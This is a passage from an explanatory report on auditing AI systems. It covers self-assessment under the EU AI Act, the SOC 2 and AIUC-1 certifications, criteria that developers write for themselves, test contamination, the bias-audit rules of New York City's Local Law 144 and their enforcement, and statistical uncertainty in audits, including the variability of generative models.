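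The Act will not necessarily require an outside audit of the hiring tool. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) classify the Act's conformity assessments for high-risk systems as internal auditing, because the provider or its contractors carry them out. They cite an earlier argument by the legal scholar Lilian Edwards that such self-assessment is not sufficient oversight, and they want researchers and civil society groups to have access to models and data. They wrote before the amendment, but its longer deadline does not address their objection. Vague wording does more damage under self-assessment because the company interpreting it benefits from a generous reading.

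NIST approaches the subject through measurement and guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework has no direct route to certification, as the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and neither does its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. Government evaluators from nine countries, including the United States, and the EU have also agreed on some common practices for testing advanced AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) refers to NIST's publication on evaluation, NIST AI 800-2, but does not cover how to interpret results. Laboratories that follow such practices should produce more comparable scores, but they would still need someone else to decide which scores are acceptable.

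SOC 2 comes from accounting, and independent accountants use it to examine a company's controls over the security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy of its systems. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed a revision with new points on AI, including model monitoring, training data management, attacks through manipulated prompts, and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the criteria, if approved, would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Until then, a SOC 2 report on the hiring tool's vendor might be entirely favourable without covering how the tool scores people.

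AIUC-1 is meant to fill that gap for AI agents. The July 2026 release contains 51 current requirements, on subjects from leaks of personal data to invented facts. AIUC-accredited auditors check the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The AICPA has now joined the scheme. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

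AIUC-1 comes closer to a performance standard than the others because it requires actual tests of the agent. Five of its requirements call for outside experts to test at least every three months for problems such as harmful outputs or unauthorised use of tools, but they don't specify how well the agent must do. Another requirement is to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, so a company could apparently satisfy it with documents alone. Zeltser warns that this is also true of some of the safety requirements. AIUC-1 also does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and what counts as part of it.

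AIUC is fairly candid about these limits. It tells the Financial Stability Board that people should not treat certification as equivalent to assurance, because a certificate ordinarily shows that specified criteria were met and may not show that the right controls work in a particular deployment. It also discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance.

### Criteria the auditee writes for itself

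When neither a law nor a published standard sets the threshold, the audited organization often sets it. Under the Digital Services Act, large online platforms define the benchmarks for their own audits. Under AIUC-1, companies draw up their own list of risks, and outside experts test part of it. The practice matters most among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many publish a safety framework stating which dangerous abilities they will test for and which safeguards they will apply.

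According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include several of these developers, the developer in such frameworks typically assesses first what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Outsiders may, "where appropriate", confirm the developer's evaluations or claims at either stage. Under a White House accord with large AI companies, released on 29 September 2026, each developer is likewise to design its own safeguards and then have outsiders check that they are effective.

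Letting developers write the criteria they are audited against is reasonable in some respects. Developers know the most about what their newest models can do, and a legislature that set a numerical threshold today might have to change it within months. A published commitment also gives outsiders something definite to check. Without one, they could call a release reckless but could not say that the company had broken its own rule. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outside assessors can contribute expertise and independent methods. Accountants also accept criteria written by the auditee, provided the criteria pass the five tests and are available to readers.

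An audit against a company's own promises can verify only that the company kept them. Suppose two developers test their models on the same set of dangerous tasks. The first promises to add safeguards to any model that completes more than 20% of the tasks. It releases a model that completes 25%, adds no safeguards, and fails its audit. The second sets its threshold at 60%, releases a model that completes 50%, also adds no safeguards, and passes. A reader who saw only the audit results would choose the second model, even though it is more capable of harm.

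Comparison is even harder in practice because developers don't use the same tasks. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article on the work of Brundage and colleagues, notes that developers view risks differently and have no standard measures of them, which makes the audits hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues find that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. In all three fields, public authorities or professional bodies write many of the criteria.

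Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". When an outside auditor applies a developer's framework, the developer no longer grades itself but still writes its own test.

The auditor can partly address the first half by applying the five tests strictly. A promise to use "appropriate safeguards" for "significant" risks is no more suitable than "the tool is fair", and the auditor should decline to give an opinion on it. The auditor can also report whether the developer loosened a limit shortly before a release that would have broken it. But a lax threshold may still be clear, and refusing vague promises will not make anyone adopt a strict threshold. Someone outside the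 company has to set at least the minimum criteria if they are to protect the public.

The White House accord does not fill this gap. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. She wants assessors to use defined criteria and explain their methods. Schellman, the first auditor accredited for AIUC-1, stands to gain from stricter rules, but her reading of the accord does not depend on that interest.

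### When companies prepare for the test

When audit criteria come from outside the company, the company can still improve its result without improving the system if it knows exactly what the auditor will test.

A system can pass an audit it should fail if the test questions were in its training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. Suppose a standard requires hiring tools to rank at least 80% of pairs of employees correctly, and all auditors use the same 1,000 published pairs. One vendor's tool gets 70% right on people it has never seen. If 400 of the published pairs end up in its training data, the tool may get all 400 right, along with 420 of the other 600, and pass with a score of 82%. This can happen without cheating, because developers who collect training data from the internet can pick up test questions by accident.

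The usual remedy is to hold test items back. The auditor draws 1,000 pairs that the vendor has never seen, and the score falls to about 70%. Items do not stay secret forever, particularly if the auditor must send them to the vendor's servers to get a score, so the auditor also has to replace some or all of them from one audit to the next.

This seems to conflict with the rule that readers must be able to see the criteria. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests a way to reconcile the two. Evaluators should state what risk or opportunity they are testing for and the setting the results apply to, so that readers can judge whether the design suits the purpose. The British government's AI Security Institute summarises the Canadian proposal as maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold material that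 could help an attacker or contaminate later tests. For the hiring tool, the auditor could publish the 80% threshold, the occupations and the method of choosing pairs, but not the pairs themselves. After retiring a set of pairs, the auditor could publish it so that the vendor and others can check it for mistakes.

Changing the test pairs each year makes results harder to compare. If one tool scores 78% this year and another scores 82% on next year's pairs, the second tool may be better or the new pairs may be easier. Examination boards deal with this by repeating some questions. Suppose 200 secret pairs appear in both years and each tool gets 150 of them right. Most of the four-point difference then probably comes from easier pairs, although with only 200 repeated pairs, the equal scores could be partly due to chance. Repeated pairs are also the most likely to leak, so an auditor who relies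 on them for comparison must eventually replace them too.

If every auditor used the same test, results would be easier to compare, but all the auditors would miss the same problems. AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". A standard could require a common set of items for comparison and let each auditor add others.

Keeping items secret does not help when the measure is flawed. The vendor can meet the five-point limit by raising enough women's scores from 68 to 71, while most of the successful men score above 85. Women would then reach interviews at nearly the same rate as men but rank at the bottom of every recruiter's list. The auditor would find the same small gap with any set of applicants, so the criterion would have to change, perhaps to compare average scores or the numbers of men and women hired.

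## How outputs are turned into measures: New York City's hiring audits

If a vendor can meet the five-point limit just by nudging women's scores over the cut-off, the gap in interview rates is poor evidence of whether women have a fair chance of getting the job. Psychologists who design tests would say the gap lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure.

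A measure can fall short because it leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, or because it also picks up something else. Suppose a nursing job requires a licence, and 80% of the women who apply and 56% of the men have one. A tool that passes exactly the licensed applicants selects men at 0.7 times the rate of women, although it treats all licensed applicants alike. Now suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men have a licence, and the tool passes half of the women and half of the men. The rates are equal, but the tool must have rejected some licensed women and passed some unlicensed men. Even if every auditor calculated these rates correctly, they would be a poor guide to fairness.

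New York City requires the same measure of bias for every hiring tool its law covers, and researchers have collected the results.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the rules that implement it took effect on July 5, 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out those rules. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

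The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. These tools produce a simplified output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, using inputs or weights that a computer at least partly chooses. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

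The law would probably cover the employer in the hiring case, because its recruiters seldom look at anyone who scores below 70. If they read every CV and gave the score no more weight than the CV, the same tool would fall outside the law. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that the law would also not cover a scoring formula whose weights a person had set by hand, even if that person had intended to discriminate.

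A covered employer may not use the tool if its last bias audit was more than a year ago. The auditor must be independent of the employer and the vendor. The employer is responsible for the audit even when a vendor built the tool and holds the data, partly because the city has no jurisdiction over most vendors. But several employers can share an audit, and in practice a vendor may arrange it.

Before using the tool, the employer must post on the jobs section of its website:

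- the date of the latest audit and the date it began using the tool
- the source of the data and an explanation of it
- the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and their impact ratios
- the number of people assessed whose sex or race is unknown

Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant, which makes the cost of ignoring the law hard to estimate.

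### Calculating an impact ratio

The rules contain two formulas, one for tools that select applicants or sort them into classes and one for tools that score them.

- **Selection rate** = people in a group who move forward ÷ people in that group who applied
- **Scoring rate** = people in a group who score above the median of all applicants ÷ people in that group with a score

In both cases, the impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants in one group and 19 of 50 in another. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.38, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76. One more successful applicant in the smaller group would raise it to exactly 0.80, so an auditor should be careful about drawing conclusions from such small numbers.

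The auditor compares the two sexes, then seven categories of race and ethnicity, then the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, so a complete audit has 23 ratios. In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.979. Only one of the 23 ratios is below 0.8, that of Native American women, at 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 who applied.

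The auditor may leave that ratio out, because the rules let auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 people make up well under 1%. The published summary must still justify the exclusion and give the group's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths guideline that US recruiters use comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, in which federal agencies stated that they would generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. An employment practice has an adverse, or disparate, impact if it disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. In the example above, a ratio of 0.76 would count as evidence of adverse impact, but 0.80 would not.

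The rule is a screening device. An employer whose ratio is below 0.8 is likely to face scrutiny and may have to justify the practice. A higher ratio usually creates a presumption in the employer's favour but doesn't rule out a claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law in most workplaces, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". According to Groves and colleagues, critics say it was an arbitrary bureaucratic compromise with no empirical basis.

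New York City adopted the federal method of calculating impact ratios but not the federal threshold. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool that scores 0.4 after publishing the result. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but different agencies enforce them.

A New York bias audit is not quite an audit by ISO's definition, because the law prescribes what to measure but sets no standard for judging the result. An auditor could give an opinion on whether the ratios were calculated correctly, but not on whether the tool passed.

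An impact ratio of 0.8 serves as an unofficial pass mark. In nine of Groves and colleagues' 17 interviews, auditors described it as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy their clients. Publishing a lower ratio is risky for an employer because, as Wright and colleagues explain, no federal body has promised to protect companies whose local audits reveal a possible violation of federal law.

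The threshold's federal standing has since become less certain. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. Federal agencies may therefore give low ratios less attention, but New York City employers would still have to calculate and publish their ratios.

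### Where the cut-off falls

The scoring formula has a more basic weakness. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer with a few dozen vacancies and 6,000 applicants interviews far fewer than half of the applicants.

The table uses invented figures for two groups of 1,000 applicants each. The scores stay the same throughout, and only the cut-off changes.

| Applicants who pass | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Impact ratio |
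|---|---|---|---|
| Top 95% | 97% | 93% | 0.96 |
| Top half (the city's formula) | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |
| Top 30% | 33% | 27% | 0.82 |
| Top tenth | 13% | 7% | 0.54 |

The city's formula gives 0.92, which is above four-fifths. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, it interviews 130 people from group A and 70 from group B, and the ratio is far below four-fifths. An audit that reported only the median-based ratio would be correct but would miss this disparity.

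Ratios also tend to look good when a tool rejects few people. In the first row, the tool rejects 7% of group B and 3% of group A. Members of group B are more than twice as likely to be rejected, but the impact ratio is 0.96.

The median does let an auditor calculate a single result when a vendor supplies data from 20 employers with 20 different cut-offs, without finding out what each employer does with the scores. But using it weakens construct validity, because employers judge applicants against their own cut-offs, not the median. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend measuring differences along the whole range of scores. For the hiring tool, an auditor could report ratios at the median, at 70 and at a few higher scores without any new data on the applicants.

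### What the ratio omits

Neither formula measures whether the tool selects good employees. The second worked example in the city's rules concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor calculates the ratios, which go as low as 0.33 for Asian women, without examining whether the score reflects how a person would fit in or whether fitting in matters for the job.

An audit also does not have to examine disability, age, religion or pregnancy, although employers have long discriminated on these grounds too. A tool that analyses speech might reject most applicants with a stammer and still have excellent ratios for sex and race. Adding a ratio for disabled applicants would not entirely solve this, because an average over all of them could hide the effect on those who stammer.

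Other critics focus on what the rules leave to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that auditors must work out for themselves how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, raise problems with the data requirements, the choice of groups, the metrics and the reliability of the data. They work for the audit firm Eticas and found these problems while building software to carry out the city's audits.

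Missing data may be the most damaging omission, because it affects even the groups that the law covers. Many applicants decline to give their sex or race, and the auditor must count them but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change a group's selection rate. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selects *s*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

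The method gives a wide range of possible ratios for the city's first worked example. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, and their published ratio is 0.84. Another 250 people have an unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If the tool had selected all 250 instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

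If all the missing applicants came from one group, 70% of the ratios in the published audits that gave the necessary figures could fall below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is unlikely. The share drops to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the known ones in sex and race.

An auditor could easily narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the rules don't require. If the tool selected 120 of the 250 and the white selection rate were held fixed, the lowest possible ratio for Black applicants would rise to 0.63 and the highest would fall to 1.10.

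### Pooled and artificial data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from actual use of the tool. These records may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's worked example because it appears to merge all the data, although US employment standards already assess adverse impact separately for each position. Invented figures for two jobs illustrate the danger of merging.

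| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Warehouse worker | 60 of 300 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs together | 180 of 500 (36%) | 163 of 500 (32.6%) | 0.91 |

The impact ratio for women is below four-fifths for each job but well above it for the two jobs combined, because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get. An auditor who follows the city's example would publish the combined ratio, 0.91.

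When there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rules define as any data other than historical data. The audit must explain where the test data came from, but the rules set no standard for how closely it must resemble real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that at least one audit had created applicants' scores with a random number generator. Another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Such results accurately describe the artificial data but may be unrelated to how the tool treats real applicants.

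### Who has complied

About five months after the rules took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for audits and notices from 391 employers. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice.

These figures are low, but they do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool is not covered. It may be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor, or it may have completed an audit and kept it private or put it where nobody can find it. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but can seldom confirm that it has not.

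The same discretion also affects the published results. According to Gerchick and colleagues' account of this study, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the audits exceeded 0.8. Employers with poor ratios had the most reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, so this figure is not reliable evidence about hiring tools in general.

Gerchick and colleagues later searched more widely, looking over about 18 months for every audit published under the law. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had published one. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier 96%, which is a share of ratios rather than audits, because an audit with up to 23 ratios has many chances to include a low one. All the low ratios were in the breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, and none were in the overall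 comparisons of men with women.

The law relies on job seekers to find this information and act on it. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the study by Wright and colleagues, concludes that they can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices. A job seeker who does find a low ratio learns little about her own chances if the employer has pooled its data with other employers'.

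### What auditors found difficult

Groves and colleagues studied the law from the auditors' perspective in a project by the research organisations Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society. They invited 42 people and interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part, and the large management consultancies were not yet doing this work, so the interviews cover only part of the market.

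The researchers conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing system. They attribute this partly to industry lobbying, which narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four auditor roles, each with its own services.

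According to these interviews, much of an auditor's work consisted of managing relationships. The law's fixed formula removed one source of disagreement, but auditors still had to help clients decide whether the law covered their tools, persuade vendors to release records, and explain a ratio for which the law set no acceptable level.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, reviewed policies, made test complaints and re-examined the city's own checks. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective".

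The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, so the low number of complaints did not show that employers were complying. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

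The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and where the results appeared. The difference suggests that the first review was superficial, since the department had not used its own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were actual violations. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists, so neither review could detect an employer that had published nothing.

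The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audits under the law, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether audits were up to date and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up ways to find violations without a complaint.

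Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it.

### Changes in 2026

The formulas have apparently not changed since they took effect in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official page for the rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still gave the same version in July 2026.

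Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the department that enforces the audit rules early in the year. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new division for research and data analysis, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

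Tougher enforcement of Local Law 144 is therefore plausible, but so far it is mostly a prediction by lawyers who advise employers on how to prepare for it. Levine's early priorities have included pricing and subscriptions as well as automated decisions. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits that use the median score as the cutoff and leave out the same groups.

Other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they publish any ratios. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from New York City's but leaves out the bias audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law will require employers to tell applicants about the tool and the data it uses. If someone sues for discrimination, a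 court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test but lets them choose the method.

### How comparable the results are

New York's fixed metric made it possible to pool results across audits, which could not be done with announcements of voluntary audits like HireVue's. The New York audits used broadly the same groups and calculations, so Gerchick and colleagues could combine results from 11 auditors and 22 vendors into one dataset and examine how often ratios fell below 0.8, and for which groups.

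Impact ratios are less comparable across audits than the shared formula suggests. A ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, because auditors interpreted the rules on choosing a comparator group differently. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, and the first group is very small. An auditor who compares everyone with the first group reports a ratio of 0.70 for the third. An auditor who sets the small group aside and uses the second as the comparator reports 0.84, so the tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

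Readers also need to know what each figure describes. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job, and in 86% they could not identify when the employer first used the tool. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so only readers who had saved the old version could compare the two. Without version numbers, a change in the ratio could reflect a new model, different applicants or both.

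People still claimed more than the common metric could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", in some cases when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The researchers recommend that auditors reach a conclusion under clear, published guidelines, which would require someone to set the threshold that New York left out.

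The researchers found identical numbers in different employers' reports and thought that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably all posted results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. The rules allow employers to share an audit, so this may be lawful, but an applicant comparing two of these employers could be looking at the same set of figures.

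## Sampling, uncertainty and repeatability

If four employers post identical figures from one analysis of HireVue's tools, a reader could mistake them for four audits that agree, but audits can only agree if someone repeats the work. An audit is repeatable if the same auditor gets the same result again using the same method on the same system. It is reproducible if a different auditor, working independently on the same question, also gets that result.

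An audit can be repeatable without being reproducible. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to reproduce published audits of the app's video recommendations. The earlier researchers had used automated accounts in controlled tests of whether watching, liking or following most affected what TikTok showed next. Redoing this work took about nine person-months, partly because one team's published code lacked essential parts and another team's was no longer available.

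When Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their own tests with new accounts shortly afterwards, they reached the same conclusions. But their results differed from those of the earlier audits, in which following an account had the strongest effect. In the new tests, run more than three and a half years after the first audit, watching videos had the strongest effect. Both TikTok and details of the method had changed in the meantime, and either could explain the difference. Using a different measure of how similar two videos were could also change the findings.

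Several New York hiring audits failed a simple arithmetic check. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates in them that did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, although the same table listed all three figures.

### The interval around an impact ratio

In the earlier impact-ratio example, a tool selected 100 of 200 applicants in one group and 19 of 50 in another, for a ratio of 0.76. A second auditor who examined the next 250 applicants would probably get a different ratio, even if the tool had not changed, because different people would have applied. A 95% confidence interval shows how large such differences might be. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true ratio.

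Statisticians usually calculate this interval on the natural logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio can't go below zero but can go far above one. If the tool selects *s* of *n* people in each group, the standard error of the logarithm is:

√(1/*s*₁ − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*s*₂ − 1/*n*₂) = √(1/100 − 1/200 + 1/19 − 1/50) = 0.194

The logarithm of 0.76 is −0.274. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −0.655 and 0.106, which convert back to ratios of 0.52 and 1.11. So the tool might select the second group at about half the rate of the first, or it might slightly favour the second group. Since 0.8 is well inside the interval, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive rather than as a pass or a fail.

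An audit rule therefore has to specify how to treat a tool whose interval includes 0.8. If a tool fails only when its whole interval is below 0.8, nearly every employer with few applicants will avoid failing. Under a rule that requires the whole interval to be above 0.8 to pass, hardly any of these employers will pass, even with a fair tool. If the rule gives only a threshold, two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts from the same table.

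The interval matters only if the audit draws a conclusion about the tool in general, because 0.76 exactly describes what happened to those 250 people. New York's published ratios likewise describe past results, but a job seeker who reads one wants to know how the tool will treat her. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and including them can widen the range much further.

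### How many applicants an audit needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. To detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, an auditor needs about 385 people in each group, or about 390 with a slightly more exact formula. Rates of 10% and 8% have the same impact ratio, 0.8, but the auditor would need about 3,200 people in each group. Detecting the same relative disadvantage therefore takes far more applicants when an employer is selective.

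With 200 people in one group and 50 in the other, the statistical power to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 40% is about 25%. About three times out of four, the auditor would find "no statistically significant difference" even though the tool disadvantaged one group, and readers can easily mistake that phrase for a pass.

The employer in the hiring case has 6,000 applicants a year, but its five-point limit applies separately to each occupation and each six-month period. With ten equally popular occupations and equal numbers of men and women, only 150 men and 150 women apply for each occupation in each period. Detecting a difference between 30% and 25% takes about 1,250 men and 1,250 women. The employer would need more than four years to get that many applicants for one occupation, but the vendor updates the tool several times a year.

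Combining occupations or employers would supply more applicants but can hide gaps, and invented applications may not resemble real ones. Where an auditor can query a system freely, making more queries can help more than seeing inside it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that in simulated audits of small classifiers, more queries and computing power improved estimates of the gap between two groups more than deeper access to the model did.

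### Small groups and many comparisons

For very small groups, even an extreme result may be due to chance. A tool that selects half of all applicants regardless of group will reject everyone in a group of three one time in eight. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how high a rejection rate must be before it counts as evidence of a disparity.

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines characteristics. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' health risks, has 78 patient groups with a median size of 308. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30 people. By the formula above, a comparison of two groups of 308 with rates near 50% has 80% power to detect a gap only if it is at least 11 percentage points. For two groups of 30, the gap would have to be about 36 points.

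New York lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable ratios but can conceal discrimination year after year. An auditor could instead publish the counts with a wide uncertainty interval for the ratio and, if the tool has not changed, combine several years of data.

Testing many groups creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. A full New York audit has 23 ratios. Three are always 1 because each breakdown compares its top group with itself, which leaves 20 comparisons. If the tool treats everyone equally and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This figure is approximate because the groups overlap.

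The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, detecting a difference between 50% and 40% then requires about 730 people per group instead of about 385. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a less strict correction, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups the auditor flags, but it still depends on a sound underlying test. In simulations, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined the procedure with four tests, and two of them produced substantially too many false flags at the group sizes it considered.

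### What changes with generative models

A fixed scoring formula gives the same CV the same score every time. If the vendor replaces it with a general-purpose language model that reads each CV and writes an assessment, the auditor has to deal with variation in the tool as well as in the applicants.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero a model should in theory always give the same answer to the same prompt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents ten times in each of 12 set-ups on 500 software repair tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within each set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the differences.

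One of these agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. An auditor could truthfully report any of these figures, so the criteria must specify which one to report. For a model that must refuse dangerous requests, the chance of at least one failure in five attempts is more informative than the average, because a user can ask again. A job applicant is assessed only once and needs the model to be consistent.

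An audit's result can also depend on the computer that runs the model. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records, threshold and audit code fixed and varied how the computer carried out the calculations. In one test, a language model predicted from census records whether people had jobs, and the criteria allowed a gap of up to five percentage points between the sexes. With high-precision numbers, the model selected 45% of people and failed with a gap of 5.7 points. In a common configuration that is cheaper to run and uses 8-bit numbers, it selected 54% and passed with a gap of 4.2 points. It failed again when the researchers adjusted the threshold so that it selected as many people as it had with high-precision numbers.

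Such reversals were uncommon, and none of the configurations changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule. For three of the models, reduced-precision configurations changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the threshold and none of the other 43. An auditor who had reported those 17 results as inconclusive would have avoided all 6 reversals.

Prompts can have a much larger effect, although some of the largest differences come from mistakes. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one model's score varied by 56 points when only the prompt template and the place where the software read the answer were changed. Most of that spread came from a template and a reading position that were incompatible, and the three compatible combinations differed by two points. In a similar comparison of scoring methods, two other models' scores changed by 12.6 and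 1.6 points, so an auditor cannot apply one standard correction to every model.

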